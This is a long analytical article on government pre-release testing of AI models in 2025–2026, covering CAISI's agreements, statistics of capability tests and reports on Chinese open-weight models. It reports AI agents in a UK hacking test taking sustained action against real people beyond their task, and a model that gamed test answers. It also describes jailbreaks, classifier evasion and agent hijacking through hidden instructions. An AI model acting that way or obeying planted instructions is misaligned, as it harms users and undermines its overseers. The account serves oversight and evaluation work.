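CAISI's scientists run the tests, but evaluators from other agencies may join them and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. Microsoft gave the government's expertise as a reason for taking part. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that companies could not test for risks to national security and public safety on their own.

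Some of the expertise is secret, which limits where a test can take place. A weapons scientist can't type a classified fact into a company's ordinary chat service, because that would reveal it. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such tests, while Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there. How often these tests happen is not public.

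The test environment also has to keep the model from acting outside it. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered their design. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

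Deciding whether to give an agent internet access during a test is hard for any tester, including CAISI. Testing without access is safest, but it can also give the most misleading results, because the agent may score lower than it would if a criminal used it.

### What CAISI found in 2025

The best-documented CAISI finding on an American product concerns ChatGPT Agent. In July 2025, a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents found two previously unreported security flaws in it. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

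CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it got past those protections and built a demonstration that worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

In a shorter test, the team might have concluded that both flaws were harmless. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but the team attacked the product after its release, so a programme limited to pre-deployment tests could have missed the problem. The risk also differed from those the AI Action Plan stresses. The flaws endangered the product's users and had no bearing on whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

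To test Anthropic's safeguards against misuse, CAISI and the British institute attacked several versions of its classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment. They found inputs that misled the classifiers, several ways to disguise a harmful request, and universal jailbreaks, each of which unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses one at a time, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and it had recently turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account in September 2025. It did not say how long any of the fixes took or separate CAISI's findings from the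 British institute's.

The two governments added almost nothing to these accounts. Two weeks later, NIST published a short notice crediting CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". Both NIST and UK AISI referred readers to the companies' blog posts. The public knows about these tests only because the companies chose to describe them, and both had good reason to publicize flaws they had found and fixed with the government's help. OpenAI's account is more convincing because it includes specifics such as the success rate and CAISI's first, mistaken judgement, but outsiders can't tell whether either company left out a worse finding.

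### What the developer does with the results

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing its abilities, testing and safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI left the government's tests out of its long account of o1, but by 2026 its system card for GPT-5.5 had a section on CAISI's evaluation of the model's biological capabilities, next to one on tests by the outside group SecureBio. This is an improvement, although readers still learn about CAISI's test from the company whose model was tested.

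The government can restrict a model if it is unhappy with the safeguards, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government, the British institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

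The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

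That verdict is hard to use because it is second-hand and comes with no success rates or description of what the researchers tried. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, CAISI's opinion is also hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model.

The episode also raises doubts about how voluntary the testing is. CAISI could not have taken Fable 5 off the market, but its parent agency, the Commerce Department, controls exports. A company whose newest product is offline has a strong reason to agree to testing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW.

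### Measuring what a model can do

Testers most often measure capability with a task suite, a fixed set of problems on which success is easy to recognise. In one public example, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, on hacking puzzles sorted by difficulty and averaged the results over five runs. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

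The 73% score depends on how the institute ran the suite. The model could process up to 50 million tokens, or fragments of text, on each run at the harder levels, but only 2.5 million at the easier ones. A smaller limit might have lowered the score. The 73% is also an average over single runs, so the same model would probably have scored higher on Pass@10, the ten-attempt measure that the American testers used in 2024.

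The number of tasks matters as well. Suppose that officials decide a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve half of a certain class of hacking problems. They test it on 30 such problems and it solves 12, or 40%. It seems to have stayed under the threshold, but 30 problems are only a sample of the ones that an attacker might face. One standard way to work out the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

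(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share solved (0.4), n is the number of problems (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 25% to 58%. The model's true success rate could be well below the threshold or somewhat above it, so the test is inconclusive. The simpler method that the American and British testers used in 2024 gives nearly the same range, 22% to 58%. If the model had solved 120 of 300 problems, also 40%, the Wilson interval would run from about 35% to 46%, and officials could be fairly confident that the true rate was under the threshold.

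Real tests can be even smaller. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts when CAISI and the British institute tested it in July 2026. The same formula gives an interval of about 2% to 40% for the success rate. One success shows that the attack is possible but is poor evidence of how often it would work, which matters a great deal to someone defending a real network.

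The formula assumes that the problems are a random sample from some larger class and that each result is independent of the others. A hand-picked suite may not meet either assumption. If ten of the 30 problems need the same trick, the testers have less information than 30 independent results would give them. Running the model many more times on the same 30 problems would reduce the effect of luck, but would not show how it performs on problems outside the suite.

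In AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of testing language models, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse their results. The choice matters because two laboratories can honestly report different margins of error for the same scores on a 30-problem test if one is estimating performance on those problems and the other on all problems like them.

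Better statistics don't help if a test measures the wrong thing. Devin Lynch, a former official at the White House cyber office, argued that capability assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them", meaning the assumptions about who might attack and how. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Lynch wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with. CAISI can't publish every question, since some are classified and developers could train their models on the rest. It could publish the kinds of attacker it considers and what results would concern it, though an adversary might also learn something from a precise threshold.

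### Uplift trials

A task suite measures what a model can do by itself. For biological weapons in particular, officials also want to know how much the model helps a person, called uplift, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. A model may describe every step of a procedure correctly and still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to a group that may use the model or a group that may not, give both groups the same tasks, and compare how many people succeed.

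*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a large trial of this kind, in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

This is somewhat reassuring, but "no significant difference" means only that the trial could not distinguish the effect from chance. With 75 people in each group and about half succeeding, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points either way, so a trial of this size could easily miss a real improvement of ten points. The participants were also novices, so the effect on trained biologists could be quite different.

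Time is a bigger difficulty for a government tester. The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and developers had newer ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. By the end of 2026, the trial's models were far behind the frontier. There will rarely be enough time to recruit people, supervise their laboratory work and analyse the results between when a developer finishes a model and when it wants to sell it. CAISI can run a task suite much faster, but then has to guess what the score means for someone working in a laboratory.

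In November 2026, NIST issued a draft guide to measuring uplift, Special Publication 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Until NIST finalizes it, testers can use "uplift" for quite different experiments, and it will be hard to compare a developer's claim of "no meaningful uplift" with anyone else's.

### Is consent worth the price?

Supporters of voluntary testing have good evidence that it gives testers more access. Biden's reporting duty never required companies to hand over a model, but by 2025 they were volunteering unprotected models, prototype defences and lists of known weaknesses. A developer compelled by law might provide only what the law specified, and might be slower to admit a weakness to an agency that could punish it. Disclosing known weaknesses saves testers weeks of finding them again.

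Voluntary testing can also move quickly when both sides want it to, probably faster than a formal inspection. OpenAI met the British institute roughly once a week from May to August 2025 and received more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. The testers probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. Anthropic had daily contact with the government testers at critical times.

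Industry likes the arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed CAISI as the right place for work with companies "on a voluntary basis", Nextgov/FCW reported. Industry support is weak evidence that voluntary testing produces better tests, since companies would prefer voluntary rules whether or not it did.

The main objection is that the developer controls what CAISI sees and when. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to help the evaluators. It did not specify who would decide which models qualify or how early the access would come. The public terms of CAISI's agreements don't set a minimum period either. As far as outsiders can tell, a company could hand over a model a few days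 before launch and still meet its commitments. Testers would then have to rely on quick task suites, which would probably not have revealed the problem in ChatGPT Agent.

Even a punctual pre-release test may come too late for some risks, because a developer can use a model internally long before selling it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, argues that outside tests have mostly examined models through external interfaces, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern them internally. It recommends giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees to a company's systems, staff and documents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Heads of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments, but these, like pre-release tests, depend on the companies' consent.

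More access also carries a security risk. Several federal officials have questioned whether the government should hold unreleased models, since foreign spies might try to steal them, according to The Next Web. The objection applies at least as much to compulsory testing. It is a reason to protect the test site well, and perhaps to test on the developer's premises.

Voluntary testing works best when a test result helps the company as well as the public. OpenAI wanted to fix a flaw that let attackers hijack its product, and it did so within a day. A developer would have less reason to act on a finding that its model is too dangerous to sell, because it would lose money and perhaps its lead over rivals. None of the accounts of CAISI's work published by OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST describes a company delaying a release because of what CAISI found. That could mean CAISI has never found anything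 so serious, or that nobody has made such a case public.

The Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of new models in May 2026, but the framework for testing hacking ability that it finalised in August was voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Anthropic, which has more experience of CAISI's tests than most companies, wants the government to have more power. While protesting against the suspension of Fable 5, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

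## What have the government's published tests of Chinese models found?

CAISI published six reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, following the AI Action Plan's instruction to test them. It estimated that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026 and about six months behind that summer. The Chinese models generally refused fewer dangerous requests than American ones. However, CAISI also found that one Chinese model was cheaper to run than its nearest American equivalent and that another was fairly hard to hijack.

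### Testing without an agreement

CAISI can test the Chinese models without an agreement with their developers because the models are open-weight. It tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), by downloading the parameters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai could not refuse, ask for a delay or choose which version CAISI received. It also could not see CAISI's private test questions, as a company can when testers send them to its hosted service.

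CAISI tests Chinese models without the help that American developers give it, such as prototype safeguards and lists of known weaknesses. It also has to wait until a model's parameters are public, when attackers can download them too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a partial exception. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the parameters by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, so the testers probably used a hosted copy. They ran only some of their usual hacking tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted.

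### The six reports

The table gives the headline results. A dash means there is no headline figure on that subject.

| Model and date of report | American models compared | Capability | Cost | Resistance to misuse | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | One American model 35% cheaper on average | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | Repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |
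| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Modestly ahead of DeepSeek V3.1, behind leading American models on agent tasks | — | — | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks | — | — |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with a model released six months earlier, or four months earlier in hacking | — | Never refused to develop exploits, but resisted all public hijacking attacks | — |
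| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with Britain) | The leading American models, averaged | 32% on an exploit test, against 76% | — | Safeguards did not prevent exploit development | — |
| GLM-5.3 (September 2026) | — | The most cyber-capable open-weight model | — | — | — |

The DeepSeek report is the broadest, covering 19 benchmarks. CAISI found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In a table CAISI published in December, GPT-5 scored 73.5% on the Cybench hacking puzzles and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best American model was ahead by only about one point.

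CAISI's finding on agent hijacking probably matters most to businesses. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

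The jailbreak result is more dramatic but less informative, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. A determined attacker therefore has little need for a jailbreak. The 94% figure is more relevant to a company that offers the model to the public and relies on its built-in refusals.

CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking's political slant in four languages. The model was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an American user would seldom notice the censorship. CAISI had expanded its question set since its September report, so scores from the two reports cannot be compared. It has not published a comparable test of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, although the Action Plan specifically asked for tests of censorship and party talking points.

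The GLM-5.2 report is the best evidence of how a Chinese model handles dangerous requests. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on software flaws, even though each task could run for up to 300 turns. Its refusals seem to have depended more on how a request was worded than on what the model was asked to build.

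GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025, and none of 31 public attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to design attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

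Kimi K3 trailed the best American systems at hacking in American and British tests, although Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the 2.8-trillion-parameter model might rival them at a fraction of the cost. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these figures are not forecasts of success against a real company.

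Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported that the company promised to strengthen the model's safeguards before releasing it publicly about two weeks later, and to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study. The study also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and has defended its own decision to restrict a model with similar abilities. However, the security company Irregular independently found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in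 13 attack scenarios, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Weak safeguards help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. CAISI's tests don't resolve this disagreement because they measure how much a model will do for an attacker, with no equivalent measure for a defender.

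### How CAISI turns scores into months

The best-known number in these reports is the gap in months between the Chinese and American frontiers. For V4 Pro, CAISI estimated it with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to work out the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

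pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

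CAISI measures the gap in months by finding an earlier American model with about the same ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also plots ability against release date and draws a trend line for each country. By the time of the GLM-5.2 report, it was fitting these lines only to models, starting with OpenAI's o1, that had outperformed every earlier model from their own country.

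The margin of error on the scores affects the result only slightly, much less than the choice of benchmarks does. If GPT-5.5 marked the frontier that spring and GPT-5 had about V4 Pro's score, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month, so the 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress.

CAISI lists nine benchmarks for its test of V4 Pro, two of them not public, in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article, instead lists nine public benchmarks plus an internal one called PortBench. CAISI's trend lines draw on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. In fitting them, CAISI weighted the fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field.

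### How the choice of benchmarks moves the gap

This invented example uses plain averages instead of CAISI's statistical model. Three American models come out four months apart, and a Chinese model comes out at the same time as the third.

| Invented model | Mathematics test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| American, January | 70% | 20% |
| American, May | 80% | 40% |
| American, September | 90% | 60% |
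| Chinese, September | 85% | 30% |

In mathematics, the Chinese model scores 85%, halfway between the American scores for May and September, which matches the American level in July and puts it two months behind. In hacking, it scores 30%, which matches the American level in March and puts it six months behind. If the suite has two mathematics tests with these same scores and one hacking test, the Chinese model averages about 67%, the same average as the American model from May, and the gap is four months. The same scores can therefore give a gap of two, four or six months, depending on which tests are in the suite.

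Similarly, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But it was eight months behind on CAISI's suite.

The individual scores show where the difference comes from. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. It was one point behind on another science test and five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It fell far behind on only three:

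- **Hacking puzzles:** 32%, against 46% for Opus 4.6
- **PortBench**, which tests rewriting a program in another language: 44%, against 60%
- **ARC-AGI-2**, which tests abstract reasoning: 46%, against 63%

PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are the suite's two non-public tests. CAISI describes both as uncontaminated, meaning their questions should not have appeared in the models' training data. One possible explanation for the pattern is that V4 Pro was trained on material close to the public tests, which would raise its scores on those tests but not on these two. Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 gives this some support. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find, and code it had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that they reviewed. They had seen the same behaviour in closed models, though, so memorised code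 probably raises American models' scores as well.

CAISI says it committed to its test suite in advance, which rules out dropping tests after seeing the results, but it could still have chosen tests on which American models do well. PortBench, at least, doesn't seem to disadvantage Chinese models, since V4 Pro scored slightly higher on it than GPT-5.4 mini. The hacking result is less solid because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the puzzles and estimated the full score from those.

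CAISI also dropped abstract reasoning from its test suite and added ExploitBench between the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports. These changes could account for part of the fall in the overall gap from eight months to six, since abstract reasoning was one of V4 Pro's weak points.

### Were the comparisons fair?

In the V4 Pro tests, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and, within each benchmark, the same token limit. This allows a better comparison than in 2024, when the testers tuned their software to Claude. CAISI also checked that it was running the Chinese models properly by reproducing some of their developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower.

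Equal token budgets can still favour one model over another. Lyptus Research measured a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex reached tasks of about three hours with two million tokens and ten and a half hours with ten million, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. CAISI allowed about one million tokens for each hacking puzzle, by its own weighted count. A model that makes good use of extra time would score lower under that limit than it would for an attacker who let it run longer, and CAISI has not published how the gap between models changes with the budget.

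The comparison is most uneven in how it treats safeguards. In the 2026 capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards disabled, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. This is the right way to find out what the models can do, but ordinary customers can't get those versions, while anyone can download the Chinese model. For a criminal without special access, the practical gap in hacking is therefore smaller than the reported gap.

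In the misuse tests, CAISI turned the American models' filters back on but tested the Chinese models with no added filters. This setup reflects how GLM-5.2 behaves for someone who downloads it and runs it as it comes, but Z.ai's hosted service could have its own filters. CAISI did not test the hosted services of Z.ai or DeepSeek for its GLM-5.2 report, and it acknowledged that the results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. The misuse findings may therefore overstate the risk for the many businesses that use models through such services.

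The price comparison also depends on narrow choices about which model and tasks to include. For V4 Pro, CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It then counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. On individual benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

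CAISI used each developer's list prices, in dollars per million tokens.

| | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much for new input but only about a fifth as much for input that the service has already processed. An agent sends its record of earlier steps back to the model at every turn, so long tasks involve a lot of repeated input, which makes V4 Pro's pricing more favourable. A company that downloaded the model and ran it itself would pay for hardware and electricity instead, and CAISI's figures don't cover those costs.

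The exploit scores also differ between reports. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In the joint test with Britain two weeks later, the same model scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder. Chance would not normally produce a difference that large, so the two set-ups probably differed. The ranking is unaffected, because the leading American models averaged 76.2% in the joint test, but the discrepancy is a reason not to give much weight to a gap of two or three points.

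### Do other measurements agree on the gap?

Several other groups estimated the gap in 2026. Most compared open models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar because the strongest open models were Chinese and the strongest closed models were American.

UK AISI's trends report put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in overall capability since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3.

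| Source | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, overall | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models, hacking | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates for hacking agree fairly well, and CAISI's is at the low end, which would be surprising if the agency were trying to make Chinese models look bad. CAISI's figures for overall capability are higher than Epoch's, but the two use different benchmarks and Epoch's figure is an average over several months, so the difference may not be due to bias.

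The British range is wide because the result depends on task length. GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from February 2026 on short exercises, but like one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that the model was strongest on short, well-defined problems. Real break-ins are usually long, so the seven-month figure may be the better guide to the danger. However, UK AISI found a gap of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025, so by its measurements the gap had narrowed.

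Some tests found even smaller gaps between Chinese and American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. These tests were narrower than CAISI's, and a model can match others on one skill while trailing on the rest. CAISI found the largest gaps in building working attacks on vulnerabilities, which is a different task from finding them.

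That gap may have shrunk quickly. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's score was more than twice what CAISI and its British partner had measured for GLM-5.2. Developers' own scores deserve some suspicion, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the new model had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release that spring (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026).

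### Are the reports political?

The argument that the reports are political relies mainly on the first one. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results support the first claim for the models CAISI tested, but they don't support the second as a general rule, because CAISI had tested only three models from one company. A developer in any country can produce a model that is easy to hijack if it spends little on security.

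Some of the tests were also one-sided. CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Chinese models were always likely to do worse because their developers have to satisfy Chinese censors. CAISI did not publish a matching test for narratives that favour the American government. The results are useful to people worried about Chinese propaganda, but they can't show which country's models are more politically neutral overall.

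CAISI's headline on cost was also selective. It announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but it based this on a comparison with a single American model.

The later reports are much harder to dismiss as propaganda. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, reversing its September 2025 verdict. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it harder to hijack than other Chinese models. CAISI's published key findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 do not mention a backdoor, although Lutnick had told the centre to look for them. Finding one would have helped a campaign against Chinese AI more than any other discovery. The 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also describe the set-up in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it, and most of the weaknesses described above are visible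 only because CAISI published that detail.

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* raises a different objection, that the market should devise standard tests for AI because tests should not be "imposed by government". The objection is to testing American models before release, but it has some force here too, because CAISI has a duty to promote American AI and is testing its competitors. However, outside measurements by Epoch, Lyptus and the British institute all found that open models trailed, and by similar amounts, so the central finding does not depend on CAISI's tests.

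I think politics shaped what the government chose to test and how Lutnick presented the first results, but there is little sign that it changed the scores.

### What is public about Chinese and American models

CAISI published six reports on particular models between its renaming and September 2026, all about Chinese models, although it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

Confidentiality explains part of the difference. American developers share unreleased models and details of their defences, and publishing a weakness before it is fixed would help attackers. Some tests also draw on classified knowledge. Testing a downloaded Chinese model doesn't involve a partner's trade secrets or a promise of confidentiality.

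But confidentiality can't explain all of it, because the reports on Chinese models include results for American ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of CAISI's difficult hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, in both cases with the outer safeguards disabled. So CAISI can publish the results of sensitive tests on American models, at least when it is comparing them with a Chinese one. The old institute also published full reports on Claude and o1 in 2024, when testing was just as voluntary.

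American companies have little reason to object to a table where their models score highest. A report on one company's model would be more likely to focus on its faults, and CAISI depends on that company's goodwill for access to its next model.

The Action Plan mentions publication only for the Chinese evaluations, which is enough to explain the imbalance in what the government has published. A hospital choosing an AI system can read an official account of how easily an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2, but for the American alternatives it has only the comparisons in that report and whatever the developers choose to publish.

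## Why did the June 2026 order bring in the National Security Agency?

The order appears to have brought in the National Security Agency (NSA) because hacking was the danger that alarmed officials in spring 2026, and the NSA knows hacking better than any civilian agency. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, doesn't explain the choice, so this reason is inferred from the events that led up to it. Under the order, the NSA's director decides how good a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may then voluntarily give the government early access to them.

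### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did very well on Britain's hacking puzzles. Anthropic called it "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity and gave access only to approved organisations. ABC 17 News reported that governments, banks and utility companies were worried, and that Anthropic briefed senior American officials on what the model could do.

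The NSA was one of the first users of Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the agency had the model even though the defence department, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off. The department had demanded access to Anthropic's technology for "any lawful use", and Anthropic had refused to loosen its limits on some military uses. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but the NSA evidently wanted the model enough to keep using it.

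By early May the White House was considering a compulsory review of new models before release, and Tom's Hardware named Mythos as the catalyst. Axios called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Some Democrats also wanted the spy agencies involved. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking and defence (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). He also thought the Commerce Department should have a role.

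Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the signing when technology executives were already in the building, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients. Some accounts still date the order to 21 May, but Trump signed it on 2 June.

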